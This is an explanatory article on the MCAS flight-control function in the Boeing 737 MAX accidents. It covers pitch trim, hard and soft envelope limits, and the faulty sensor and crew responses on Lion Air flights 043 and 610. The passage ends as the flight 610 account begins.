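# Automation that overruled pilots on one faulty sensor: MCAS in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and hard and soft flight limits

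## How an airliner's pitch is controlled, and who has the last word

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), traced both crashes to the same chain of events. A single sensor on the side of the nose gave a false reading. In response, a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly moved the tail to push the nose down while the pilots were trying to raise it.

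Both crews had controls within reach that could override MCAS. The way an airliner's tail works helps explain why that was not enough.

### Angle of attack and the stall

A wing produces lift because it meets the oncoming air at a slight tilt, called the angle of attack (AoA). The same thing happens to a flat hand held out of the window of a moving car. Raising the front edge a little makes the air push the hand up, and raising it further increases the push, but if it is raised too far, the lift collapses and the air just pushes the hand backwards. Beyond a critical angle, the air stops following the wing's upper surface, the wing loses much of its lift, and the aircraft stalls.

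Angle of attack differs from how high the nose points. An aircraft sinking fast with its nose level can have a high angle of attack, and one climbing steeply under full power can have a modest one. Pilots therefore cannot judge the angle from the horizon, so a sensor has to measure it.

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage, each with a small vane that turns to line up with the passing air. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610, describes how the aircraft uses their measurements. Inside each sensor, two devices measure the vane's rotation independently. One sends its signal to the computer that runs the stall warning on that side of the aircraft. The other sends its signal to a unit that uses it in calculating that side's airspeed and altitude, and that also passes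 the angle to a flight control computer, where MCAS runs. Having two devices helps if one of them breaks, but not if the whole sensor is out of adjustment. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. That one faulty sensor triggered a stall warning, made the airspeeds and altitudes on the two pilots' displays disagree, and activated MCAS once the crew had retracted the flaps.

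The stall warning is the stick shaker, a motor with an off-centre weight that vibrates the control column. Disturbed airflow usually buffets the aircraft before a stall, but in some configurations the buffet comes too late to be much use as a warning, so the shaker provides one. Each column has a shaker, and a mechanical link between the columns lets both pilots feel either one. The shaker moves no control surface, so a pilot who has good reason to think the warning is false can keep flying, although the shaking is uncomfortable. The Lion Air crew had some reason to doubt the warning because, as KNKT observed, their instruments showed a fairly level nose and a fairly high speed while the column shook.

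### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

The horizontal tail is a small wing at the end of a long lever, the fuselage. Most of the tail is the stabilizer, and the elevator is hinged to the stabilizer's rear edge. When the pilot pulls the control column back, the elevator swings up, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose rises.

On a 737 the whole stabilizer also pivots. It moves through about 17 degrees, from 4.2 degrees with its front edge up (which lifts the tail and lowers the nose) to 12.9 degrees with its front edge down. A cockpit scale shows its position in trim units. Zero is fully nose-down, 4 is level with the aircraft's centreline, and higher numbers are more nose-up.

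Pilots use the elevator for manoeuvres and the stabilizer for longer-lasting adjustments. An aircraft's balance shifts with its speed, flaps and load, and without the stabilizer the pilot would have to hold a steady pull or push on the column after each shift. Trimming means moving the stabilizer until that force disappears. American certification rules limit the force a pilot should have to hold to 10 pounds (about 4.5 kilograms) over a long period, and 75 pounds for a short time with both hands.

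A stabilizer set too far nose-down can prevent a pilot from raising the nose, even by pulling the column with full strength. This is mostly because the elevator is only the rear part of the tail and can move only so far. Some of its travel is used to cancel the stabilizer's nose-down effect, and only the rest can raise the nose. If the stabilizer moves far enough, the elevator has no travel left to raise the nose. Speed adds to the problem, because a descending aircraft tends to accelerate and the 737's elevator feel computer makes the column harder to pull as airspeed rises.

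Near the end of Lion Air 610, the flight recorder registered a pull of 103 pounds on the column, well over the 75-pound limit, but the aircraft was still going down. Earlier in the flight, the captain had kept control by holding the trim above 5 units. The stabilizer had since moved, and KNKT concluded that the elevator alone could not counter the accumulated mistrim. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, addressed this risk more generally. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for a special analysis, which would probably have identified "the potential for the stabilizer to overpower the elevator".

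### The pilot's four controls

A 737 pilot can control pitch in four ways. The pilot uses the column first, because it is already in hand and the elevator responds at once. Pulling the column back also normally activates switches that stop the electric trim from moving the stabilizer nose-down. Boeing had to disable this safeguard while MCAS was acting, because MCAS was meant to trim nose-down while the pilot pulled.

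Thumb switches on each control wheel run the electric motor that turns the stabilizer, and they override automatic trim commands, including those from MCAS. Pilots use the switches all the time in ordinary hand flying.

The two cutout switches sit side by side on the console between the pilots, just behind the thrust levers. Setting either one to CUTOUT removes electric power from the trim motor, so neither the automation nor the thumb switches can run it.

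That leaves the trim wheels, one on each side of the console, which a pilot can turn by hand. The wheels also spin whenever the motor moves the stabilizer, so they are the clearest sign in the cockpit that something is trimming the aircraft. Turning them by hand can be hard work, especially when the pilot most needs to, because the force required grows with airspeed and the degree of mistrim, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted.

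In principle, the pilot of a 737 MAX had the last word, because two switches could shut MCAS out for the rest of the flight. But these cutout switches leave the stabilizer where it is and disable the thumb switches, which are the easiest way to move it back. A pilot who uses the cutout switches late, or before trimming the nose back up with the thumb switches, stops MCAS but may still not have control of the aircraft. Cutting MCAS out after a minute of mistrim helps much less than doing so after five seconds. The panel therefore wanted the emergency procedure to put more emphasis on restoring trim electrically.

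### Fly-by-wire, hard limits and soft limits

The 737 was first certified in 1967, and its control column still moves the elevators through cables and hydraulics. The MAX introduced electronic control for the spoilers, the panels on top of the wing, but not for the elevators. MCAS was software that used the trim motor to move a different surface, the horizontal stabilizer, and its computer did not sit between the pilot's column and the elevators.

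In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot and the control surfaces. They process commands from the pilot or autopilot and send electrical signals to the actuators that move the surfaces, with no direct mechanical linkage (Airbus, 2023). Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire into wide airline use with the A320 in 1988. The rules by which the computers turn inputs and sensor readings into movements are called control laws. Because every command passes through these laws, designers can build limits into them. The natural place for these limits is the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can safely fly.

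A hard limit is a boundary that the flight computers, in their normal mode, prevent the pilot from crossing. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft goes to the limit and stays there. Airbus builds its airliners with hard limits.

A soft limit is a boundary where the controls warn the pilot and resist, but the pilot can cross it by pushing or pulling harder. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner.

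Aviation Today (1999) illustrated the difference with the load that a sharp pull-up puts on the structure. These aircraft are designed for 2.5 G, or two and a half times the normal force of gravity, and the structure has a 50 per cent margin beyond that. An Airbus pilot cannot command more than 2.5 G, whereas a 777 pilot gets alarms and a heavier control column but can still pull 5 G to avoid hitting a mountain.

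MCAS was neither a hard limit nor a soft one. It set no maximum angle of attack, and the pilot could reverse its stabilizer movements with the thumb switches, so it was not a hard limit. Its purpose was closer to that of a soft limit. The FAA explains that nose-down stabilizer gave the column the heavier feel that certification rules required as the pilot pulled towards a high angle of attack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not completely rule out that MCAS also served as a form of stall protection. But a soft limit resists the pilot only at the boundary, and the pilot can overcome it by pulling harder. MCAS made the column heavier by moving the stabilizer, the most powerful pitch surface on the aircraft. With a false sensor reading, it could do this repeatedly in ordinary flight, far from any boundary, until the pilot could no longer overcome it by pulling harder.

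Resistance is also useful as a warning only if the pilot knows what it means. In the 1994 accident at Nagoya, the crew and autopilot of an Airbus A300-600 acted against each other, and 264 people died. After reviewing this and other accidents, the FAA (1996) recommended that crews receive a description of their aircraft's envelope protections, including the conditions in which these are not available. MCAS was not officially an envelope protection, and the flight crew manuals contained no information about it, according to KNKT.

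### Two ways to be wrong

Designers of a system that can override the pilot have to weigh two possible errors. The system may let a mistaken pilot stall the aircraft or break it up, or it may stop a correct pilot from avoiding a collision. Making one error rarer tends to make the other more common, at least when the computer cannot reliably tell whether the pilot is right.

In Aviation Today, Ron Rogers and John Lauber disagreed about whether pilots should be able to exceed the airliner's G limit. Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft evaluation for the American pilots' union, worried that the limit could stop a pilot who was right to pull harder. He argued that overloading the structure is bad but flying into the ground is worse, and he wanted a sidestick button that would release an extra half G with each press. Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, worried about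 pilots who were wrong to pull harder. He replied that an extra half G could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall", and that nobody had data from which to train pilots to use such a button.

They disagreed even about the same event. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP had engine trouble high over the Pacific, its autopilot ran out of authority and disconnected, and the aircraft fell from 40,000 to 9,000 feet in about two minutes. The crew pulled 5 G in the recovery, which tore away large pieces of the tail, but they landed safely in San Francisco. Those on Rogers's side held that a 2.5 G limit might have killed the crew. Lauber held that the upset would not have happened on an Airbus, because its protections would have sacrificed altitude to maintain speed. Neither claim can really be tested. The crew's survival at 5 G does not show that 2.5 G would have been too little,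 and Lauber's claim assumes that the protections would have worked as designed.

Lauber's better argument was that most fatal accidents involved either loss of control or a sound aircraft flown into the ground, so a designer should guard against those before worrying about the rare pilot who needs 3 G. Airbus now says loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. That figure does not settle the dispute over hard and soft limits, because newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, and Airbus itself counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the types that have such protection.

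The debate also left out faulty sensor data. Rogers's pilot is right because the designers did not foresee the situation, so the computer applies the wrong rule to correct data. On the two MAX flights, the rule would have been harmless if the data had been correct, but the computer received a false angle of attack and opposed pilots who were right to pull the nose up. A designer who considers only how often pilots make mistakes will miss this case, because its frequency depends on the sensors.

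Engineers who study how to divide work between people and machines often start from the principle that the human must have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argued in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that whether this principle is correct depends on the context. For a pilot pulling back on the control column, the context includes whether the computer's data about the flight are accurate and how far the stabilizer has already moved.

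## What MCAS did with a high reading, and how pilots could stop it

The original MCAS software took the angle of attack from one sensor without comparing it with the other, and it moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of the stabilizer's current position. Boeing intended MCAS to make rare, brief corrections near the edge of the flight envelope, ending once the pilot eased off. That makes both choices easier to understand, though they still look reckless in a function that can point an airliner at the ground.

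### Why Boeing added it

The MAX is derived from the 737-800, one of Boeing's Next Generation (NG) 737s. Its LEAP-1B engines have larger fans than the NG's, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In ordinary flight this has little effect on how the control column feels. At a high angle of attack, though, the engine housings produce some lift, and because they sit ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, that lift helps raise the nose. The pilot then needs to pull less hard on the column to bring the aircraft closer to a stall.

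American certification rules require the pull on the column to keep growing as a pilot moves the aircraft away from its trimmed state, whether by slowing towards a stall or by tightening a turn. For turns, engineers measure this as stick force per G, the extra pull needed for each extra G of load. Pilots judge how hard they are manoeuvring partly by that force, so a column that goes light near the limit makes it easy to pull too far. According to the FAA, the MAX fell short in a few small areas of the flight envelope, near the stall and in manoeuvres at higher G. The rules still apply in those areas, although airliners do not normally fly there.

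According to KNKT, Boeing found the problem during preliminary design, studied various remedies, and settled on some aerodynamic changes plus software, MCAS. MCAS extended the Speed Trim System, which the NG already had. When a pilot is flying by hand, Speed Trim moves the stabilizer nose-down as the aircraft slows, to bring the speed back, and nose-up as it speeds up. MCAS added a second trigger, a high angle of attack. If the stabilizer moves nose-down while the pilot pulls, the pilot has to use more elevator, and therefore more force, to reach any given angle. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that using the stabilizer to change the feel of the column, instead of to trim the aircraft, was new and that the regulations had never accounted for it.

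Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots who already flew the older aircraft would need no simulator training, which costs airlines time and money. KNKT notes that a substantial difference in pitch behaviour would have required simulator training. Boeing's *737 max software updates* gives the purpose of MCAS as better pitch stability in unusual flight conditions, so that the MAX "feels and flies like other 737s".

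The FAA holds that the MAX would not have met the regulations without MCAS, but that does not establish that it would have been dangerous. While the Joint Authorities Technical Review was under way, Boeing flew progressively tighter turns with the whole Speed Trim System, including MCAS, inoperative and found no unsafe characteristics up to about 2 G. There is less evidence about stalls, because in the certification tests with the system inoperative the pilots went only one second past the start of the stick shaker. In turns, at least, MCAS seems to have served more to meet the regulations and keep the handling familiar to pilots than to protect against a known danger.

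### The argument over "anti-stall"

Many news reports called MCAS an anti-stall system, a name Boeing rejected with some justification. MCAS did not push the control column forward, as the stick pushers on some aircraft do, or hold the angle of attack below a maximum. Its first version mainly addressed how the column felt in high-speed manoeuvres.

The second version of MCAS was more clearly related to stalls. KNKT records that Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 to improve the aircraft's "stall characteristics and identification" at low speed with the wings level. The revision raised the limit on a single MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the same reason for the change, stating that the low-speed stall characteristics had been unacceptable with Speed Trim alone.

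"Identification" here means that a stall is unmistakable to the pilot, for instance because the nose drops and the pilot cannot readily stop it. The manufacturer must show this to certify an airliner. In Boeing's flaps-up tests the nose did drop, but the panel thought it likely that MCAS had caused this by moving the stabilizer. The test pilots had also stopped moving the column when another device, which makes the column heavier at high angles of attack, activated, so they may not have pulled hard enough to find out whether they could have held the nose up.

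If MCAS supplied the nose drop, it was arguably part of a stall identification system. Under the accepted guidance, a single failure must not set off such a system by mistake, but one bad sensor could set off MCAS. The panel left the classification open because it depends on how the aircraft stalls without help from software, and it asked the FAA to find out. So Boeing's description fits the high-speed function well but the low-speed extension badly, and the classification affects whether the single-sensor design was acceptable.

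### One sensor and one computer at a time

The MAX has two flight control computers. Each contains MCAS, but only one, the master, runs it on any given flight. The left computer received its angle of attack from the left sensor and the right computer from the right sensor, so MCAS depended on a single sensor whichever computer was master.

The left computer becomes master when the aircraft powers up, and the two computers then alternate with each flight. Lion Air 610 was the aircraft's first flight of the day, so the master was the left computer, which took its readings from the faulty left sensor.

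The alternation made such a fault harder to trace. Suppose the left sensor reads far too high and the aircraft stays powered up all day. On the first flight, the left computer is master, and MCAS may push the nose down. On the second, the right computer takes over with good data, and MCAS does not activate. The false stall warning and disagreeing airspeeds would remain, but the nose-down commands, the most dangerous symptom, would have stopped without a repair.

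Another system on the aircraft did compare the two sensors. Boeing intended every MAX to show pilots the message AOA DISAGREE when the sensors differed, as the NG did. But the supplier's software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a display update in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the gauge, so its crews could not get the message.

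Even a working message would not have stopped MCAS, because it went to the pilots and not to the control law. KNKT points out that the checklist for the message called for no action by the crew. The message would have given them a clue to why the column was shaking. MCAS did not compare the sensors before moving the stabilizer until it was redesigned after the accidents.

### From activation to reset

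MCAS acted in flight only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up, and the angle of attack received by the master computer was above a threshold. The threshold varied with Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.

MCAS then used the angle of attack and the Mach number to calculate how far to move the stabilizer. In one activation it could move the stabilizer at most 2.5 degrees at low Mach, falling to 0.65 degrees at high Mach. The limit decreased because the same stabilizer movement has a greater effect at higher speed.

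The trim motor moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or 0.81 degrees in three seconds, and took just over nine seconds to move it the full 2.5 degrees. Ready For Takeoff Podcast's *RFT 375* gives the usual autopilot trim rate for a 737 with its flaps up as 0.09 units per second, a third of the MCAS rate (one unit equals one degree of stabilizer movement). Satcom Guru's *connecting dots from command to action* (2019), an article on an aviation engineering blog, explains that MCAS switched the motor to the faster rate normally used with the flaps down. Boeing had originally set the flaps-up rate to allow for three seconds of uninterrupted movement during a runaway, a fault that drives the stabilizer without a command.

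When the angle-of-attack reading was correct, MCAS's nose-down movement was temporary. Once the pilot finished the tight turn or lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell below a second, lower threshold, and MCAS moved the stabilizer back to its original position.

When a sensor was stuck on a high reading, the measured angle of attack never fell, however far the nose went down, so MCAS never returned the stabilizer. MCAS stopped after moving the stabilizer once, and without further input from the pilots it would not have moved it again while the high reading lasted.

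The pilot's own correction started MCAS again. When the pilot trimmed nose-up with a thumb switch, releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the computer was still receiving a high angle-of-attack reading five seconds later, MCAS ordered another nose-down movement, calculated from the angle and Mach number at that moment. According to the FAA's account, a press of any length caused the reset.

KNKT traces this behaviour to an assumption that crews would use the switches to bring the aircraft completely back to neutral trim. When a crew does this and the angle of attack remains high, it is reasonable for MCAS to reset and apply a new correction from the same starting point. But if the crew has trimmed only part of the way back, the next activation starts with the stabilizer already too far nose-down.

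The software did not account for that, because each command moved the stabilizer by a number of degrees from its current position. That number was the same whether the stabilizer was in trim or near the end of its travel. The 2.5-degree limit therefore applied to each activation separately, and nothing in MCAS limited the total.

### Why pulling back no longer stopped the trim

The column switches stop nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back, as any pilot would on feeling the nose drop. This protects against a runaway stabilizer without the pilot having to diagnose it. According to Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), Boeing had relied on this arrangement since the 707, over about 60 years and six families of airliner.

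Boeing modified the switching module on the first officer's column so that MCAS could trim the nose down even while a pilot pulled back. The module disabled the switch that normally stops nose-down trim in response to a pull, but only while MCAS was active.

Pulling back on the control column still raised the elevator during an MCAS activation, but it didn't stop the stabilizer from moving. To stop it, the pilot also had to press the thumb switch or use the cutout switches on the console. Satcom Guru argues that this undermined the maximum mistrim of 0.6 units that Boeing used to show that an out-of-trim MAX remained controllable. That figure comes from three seconds of movement at the pilot's own flaps-up trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. MCAS moved the stabilizer a third further in the same time. More seriously, a pilot who responded within three seconds only by pulling no longer stopped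 the stabilizer at all.

Boeing also changed the two cutout switches. On earlier 737s, one switch cut off the pilots' electric trim and the other cut off the autopilot's, so a crew could in principle block the automatic commands and still trim with their thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch cuts off both kinds of trim. Satcom Guru attributes the change partly to the MCAS modifications but says the other reasons for it are unclear.

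### A worked example

If a MAX is in trim at 6.0 units and flying slowly enough for MCAS to use its full 2.5 degrees, one sensor stuck on a high reading makes MCAS run for just over nine seconds. The pilot then presses the thumb switch nose-up for three seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the pilot's flaps-up trim rate as 0.2 degrees per second, so the pilot recovers 0.6 units. MCAS starts again five seconds after the pilot releases the switch.

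| Cycle | Before MCAS acts | After MCAS | After the pilot's three-second input | Net change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 (nose-down stop) | 0.6 | −5.4 |

The stabilizer reaches the stop about 43 seconds after MCAS first acts, even though the pilot trims in the right direction after every activation. The aircraft would probably be in serious trouble well before then, because the first activation takes the trim below 5 units, and the Lion Air captain kept control with the trim above that level.

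This example is simplified. Real activations vary in size with the angle of attack and Mach number, the in-trim position shifts with speed, and the pilot can interrupt MCAS at any moment. The example also assumes that the motor runs at a constant speed, whatever the air load on the tail.

The outcome depends heavily on the pilot's timing. If the pilot interrupts MCAS after three seconds and then trims nose-up for three seconds, the stabilizer moves 0.81 degrees nose-down and 0.6 degrees back, a net loss of 0.21 degrees per cycle. At that rate, it would take more than 28 cycles, or over five minutes, to use up the 6.0 units. The thumb switches drive the motor more slowly than MCAS did, so a pilot who trims nose-up for as long as MCAS trimmed nose-down reverses about three quarters of the movement. To undo a full activation, the pilot must hold the switch for 12.5 seconds.

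KNKT calculated that two full MCAS activations without correction would be enough to move the stabilizer to its maximum nose-down position. Its calculation starts with the stabilizer level with the aircraft's centreline, which leaves 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. The first activation uses 2.5 degrees, and the second uses the remaining 1.7 in a little over six seconds. An aircraft that starts in trim at 6.0 units has more room, so two activations bring the stabilizer to 1.0 unit and a third takes it to the limit.

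In the two-step case, "without correction" means that the pilots press the thumb switches between the two activations, but too briefly to move the stabilizer appreciably. The press is still long enough to reset MCAS, which otherwise would not activate a second time while the reading stayed high. A brief press was therefore worse than no press, the opposite of what a pilot would expect from a trim control.

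Automatic trim could also move the stabilizer further nose-down than a pilot could with the thumb switches. An edition of the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* that mentions MCAS gives the range of the pilots' electric trim with flaps retracted as 3.95 to 14.5 units. Autopilot trim can go down to 0.05 units, almost to the stop, and MCAS sent its commands through the automatic trim circuit. In the table, the first activation alone takes the stabilizer below the lowest setting the pilot could have selected with the thumb switches.

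### The ways out

KNKT lists three ways a crew could have kept a false MCAS activation from building up into an uncontrollable mistrim. One was to stop using the electric trim. If the pilots did not press the thumb switch, MCAS did not reset, and the mistrim stayed at the amount produced by one activation. Boeing reasoned that a pilot could counter that amount with the elevator alone. But the pilot would have to keep holding the column back against a steady force, and airline pilots learn to trim such a force away, so only someone who knew about the reset would have had a reason to leave the switch alone.

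The crew could also trim nose-up after each MCAS activation for long enough to bring the aircraft fully back into trim. Boeing expected pilots to do this, and it kept the aircraft controllable, but it did not stop MCAS from activating again. With full activations, the pilot in the worked example would hold the switch for 12.5 seconds, have a five-second pause, and then face another nine seconds of nose-down trim if nobody interrupted it. That pilot would spend almost half the time trimming, while also flying the aircraft and dealing with a shaking column and conflicting airspeeds. A colleague who took over the controls would have to do the same, or the mistrim would start to accumulate.

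The third response, using the cutout switches and then the hand wheels, was the only one that permanently stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer. The best time to do this was in the five seconds after a full nose-up correction, before MCAS could act again. Each second of MCAS movement after that would add 0.27 degrees for the pilots to wind back by hand.

Because MCAS activated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, pilots could also have stopped it by lowering the flaps or engaging the autopilot. A crew that had never heard of MCAS had no particular reason to try either one in response to nose-down trim. The autopilot was also hard to engage when it would have helped most, because it engages only if the pilot is putting little or no force on the controls and is not pressing the trim switches.

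The Runaway Stabilizer checklist was the only published checklist that called for the cutout switches, but it was hard for pilots to recognise that it applied. A typical runaway is continuous, whereas a false MCAS activation, as KNKT describes it, stopped at its limit, was interrupted when the pilot trimmed nose-up, and then left the stabilizer still for five seconds. A pilot could easily have mistaken it for Speed Trim, which also moves the stabilizer on its own during a normal climb, though more slowly.

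## Lion Air: the same fault on two flights

Two Lion Air crews took off in the same 737 MAX, nine hours apart, with the same faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On the evening of 28 October 2018, the first crew flew from Denpasar, on Bali, to Jakarta as flight 043 and landed safely. The next morning, the second crew left Jakarta as flight 610 and crashed about 11 minutes after take-off. Neither crew's manuals or training mentioned MCAS. Investigators can rarely compare two flights this similar, although the comparison covers only two crews.

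### A sensor that was wrong but not broken

The trouble began with a different sensor. From 26 October, amber flags repeatedly replaced the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display. Investigators later found that one of the two measuring devices inside the left angle-of-attack sensor had an intermittent break in its wiring and worked only when warm. The aircraft's computers could detect that kind of fault, so they rejected the signal and showed the flags. KNKT reports no false nose-down trim on those flights.

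Engineers in Manado reset circuit breakers, put off a wiring check because of rain and the risk of lightning, and released the aircraft, but the flags came back. In Denpasar on 28 October, an engineer decided to replace the sensor, which stopped the flags. But the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Because it had no electrical fault, the computers accepted its readings as valid, and the aircraft could not detect the error.

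The replacement sensor was second-hand. Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline, had removed it from an older 737 in August 2017, and Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had fitted a new vane that autumn. Xtra then had to recalibrate both measuring devices in the sensor. With the vane locked at its zero position, each device should output 45 degrees. Xtra's technicians checked this with an instrument that had a switch for "absolute" and "relative" readings. In the relative setting, the instrument subtracts from its readings the angle it was showing when someone moved the switch.

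Investigators tried this on another sensor. They turned one device to 25 degrees and switched to relative, which set the display to zero. Then they followed the manual and adjusted both devices until the display showed 45. The true output was 70 degrees, so both devices had the same 25-degree error. The sensor still passed all the tests for return to service. The size of the error depends on the device's angle when the switch is moved, so 21 degrees is as likely as any other figure.

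KNKT concluded that Xtra had most likely miscalibrated the sensor this way. Searchers never found any part of the sensor in the wreckage, so the conclusion is based on these trials and on the flight recorder, which shows the 21-degree difference starting with the take-off roll of the first flight after installation. Xtra had no written instructions for using the instrument, which the local FAA office had accepted as equivalent to the one in the manufacturer's manual. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

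The engineer in Denpasar could still have caught the error, because the maintenance manual requires a test after installation. The preferred method uses a special fixture, which Denpasar did not have. The alternative is to move the vane by hand to its upper stop, centre and lower stop, and read the angle at each position from the stall-warning computer. Boeing and the NTSB, the American accident investigator, later tried this with a sensor deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees. At the centre position, the computer showed −31.9 degrees, where the manual allows no more than 5 degrees either way. At the lower stop, it reported that the sensor was invalid. The Lion Air sensor's error of 21 degrees should also have been obvious.

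The engineer said that the sensor had passed the test, but he had not recorded the readings, although the maintenance company's procedures required it. He gave investigators photographs as evidence. One showed the captain's display before the new sensor had arrived in Denpasar, and the pictures of the stall-warning computer came from another aircraft. KNKT said only that it could not establish whether the test had succeeded. The photographs make it hard to believe that the engineer did the test properly, but they do not prove that he skipped it.

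### What the crews saw, heard and felt

Nothing in the cockpit showed the false angle while the aircraft was on the ground. After liftoff, the false angle triggered multiple warnings because several systems used it.

| Sign in the cockpit | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Stick shaker | The stall-warning computer calculates that a stall is near |
| IAS DISAGREE | The two pilots' airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for over 5 seconds |
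| ALT DISAGREE | Their altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for over 5 seconds |
| FEEL DIFF PRESS light | The device that makes the column heavier near a stall runs for over 30 seconds |
| "Airspeed low" voice alert | The calculated speed falls too close to the speed at which the stick shaker starts |

The feel pressure light indicated that the false reading was also making the column heavier, separately from anything MCAS did to the stabilizer. A pilot who felt a heavy column therefore had more than one possible explanation.

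None of these signs indicated a problem with the angle-of-attack reading. The AOA DISAGREE message would have done so. It appears when the two sensors differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, so a 21-degree error would have triggered it soon after take-off. Lion Air's aircraft could not show the message because they lacked the optional angle-of-attack gauge.

After the crash, a Boeing safety board confirmed the company's view that the missing AOA DISAGREE message was not a safety issue. That may be true for pilots in the air, but engineers also use these messages. The troubleshooting steps for AOA DISAGREE lead an engineer to measure the sensor's angle, whereas the steps for disagreeing speeds and altitudes call only for a visual inspection, and a misaligned sensor looks normal. Boeing had reasoned that maintenance alerts for a stuck or bent vane would still work, but this vane was neither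 stuck nor bent. KNKT judged that the flight 043 crew would most likely have reported the message if they had seen it, and that the engineers in Jakarta would then have found the fault.

### Flight 043: twelve activations, then the switches

Flight 043 left Denpasar about three hours late with 182 passengers. Before departure, an engineer told the captain about the missing speeds and altitudes and the new left sensor. An off-duty first officer who was qualified on the MAX was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat.

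The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for 96 minutes. At about 400 feet, the captain noticed the IAS DISAGREE message. He held the nose at 15 degrees and kept take-off thrust, then gave control to the first officer. He compared both displays with the standby instruments and found that his own was wrong. The pilot with correct instruments was soon flying, which left the captain free to look around the cockpit.

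The crew raised the flaps, and the first officer engaged the autopilot, which stayed on for about a minute. After it disconnected, MCAS began pushing the nose down repeatedly. The captain was reaching for the checklists when the pilot in the spare seat told him the aircraft was diving. He told the first officer to pitch up and retrim, who answered that the control column was heavy. At 14:25:46 UTC, the captain made an urgency call to air traffic control, giving instrument failure as the reason.

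He then noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds later. He decided to treat this as a runaway stabilizer, and at 14:28:08 he turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. KNKT counts 12 MCAS activations in the 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew reached this solution. A few minutes later, the captain turned the electric trim back on. The nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he turned the electric trim off again, and the crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

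KNKT thinks the briefing about the sensor helped the captain identify the problem. It probably helped him distrust his own display, since he handed over control before comparing the instruments. It is less clear that the briefing helped him deal with the trim. A pilot who did not know that MCAS existed had no reason to connect an angle-of-attack sensor with a moving stabilizer, and the captain's later report shows that he had not made the connection. He decided to use the switches because of what he saw the stabilizer doing.

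The third pilot gave his warning while the captain was looking down. Later he followed the flight path, listened to the radio and checked that the crew missed no checklist items. No one can tell how the flight would have ended without him. But the work must have been easier with one pilot flying, one diagnosing the problem and one watching both, and a two-pilot crew cannot divide it that way.

The captain carried on to Jakarta, although the pilot in the spare seat had asked whether they should go back. The aircraft was controllable, the forecast was good, and none of the three checklists the crew had used told them to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 27 flights by 737s between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker went off during or soon after take-off. Only five of those crews, including this one, continued to their destination. KNKT called the decision highly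 unusual, given that this crew had also had a runaway stabilizer.

### What the next crew could have known

After landing, the captain recorded the disagreeing airspeeds, the disagreeing altitudes and the feel-pressure light in the maintenance log. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought the airspeed problem had caused. He also left out the runaway stabilizer and the use of the cutout switches. The crew had put the switches back to normal, so the engineer could not tell from their position that they had been used.

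The engineer in Jakarta worked from these entries. He flushed the left-hand pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector on the elevator feel computer. The aircraft passed the tests he then ran, and he released it at 2:30 in the morning. He had omitted a leak test, but even following the procedures for the reported symptoms perfectly would have left the faulty sensor in place, because they did not include measuring the angle of attack.

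The captain had also filed an electronic safety report, which did mention the trim. He wrote that the Speed Trim System was "running to the wrong direction" and suspected that the speed difference was the cause. He sent the same text to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia and took it for a routine technical problem. Lion Air's safety office was closed for the night and acknowledged the report at about 8:30, two hours after flight 610 had crashed. The engineer and the next crew had only the log, so they lacked the most useful clue.

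A fuller log entry might have led the engineer to keep looking, or at least warned the next pilots to watch the stabilizer. It is uncertain how much it would have helped those pilots, because the voice recorder captured them discussing a faulty navigation receiver before departure, but not the problems already in the log. Indonesian rules classed flight 043 as a serious incident, which the airline had to report to KNKT without delay, but the incomplete account made it look much less serious.

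### Flight 610: the flaps and the first activation

The captain of flight 610 was 31 and had about 6,000 flying hours. The first officer was 41 and had about 5,200. As the nose wheel left the runway at 23:20:35 UTC (6:20 a.m. in Jakarta), the captain's control column began to shake, and within seconds the speed warning appeared. An unrelated alert also indicated that the automatic brakes had disarmed, probably because the aircraft had lifted off and briefly touched down again.

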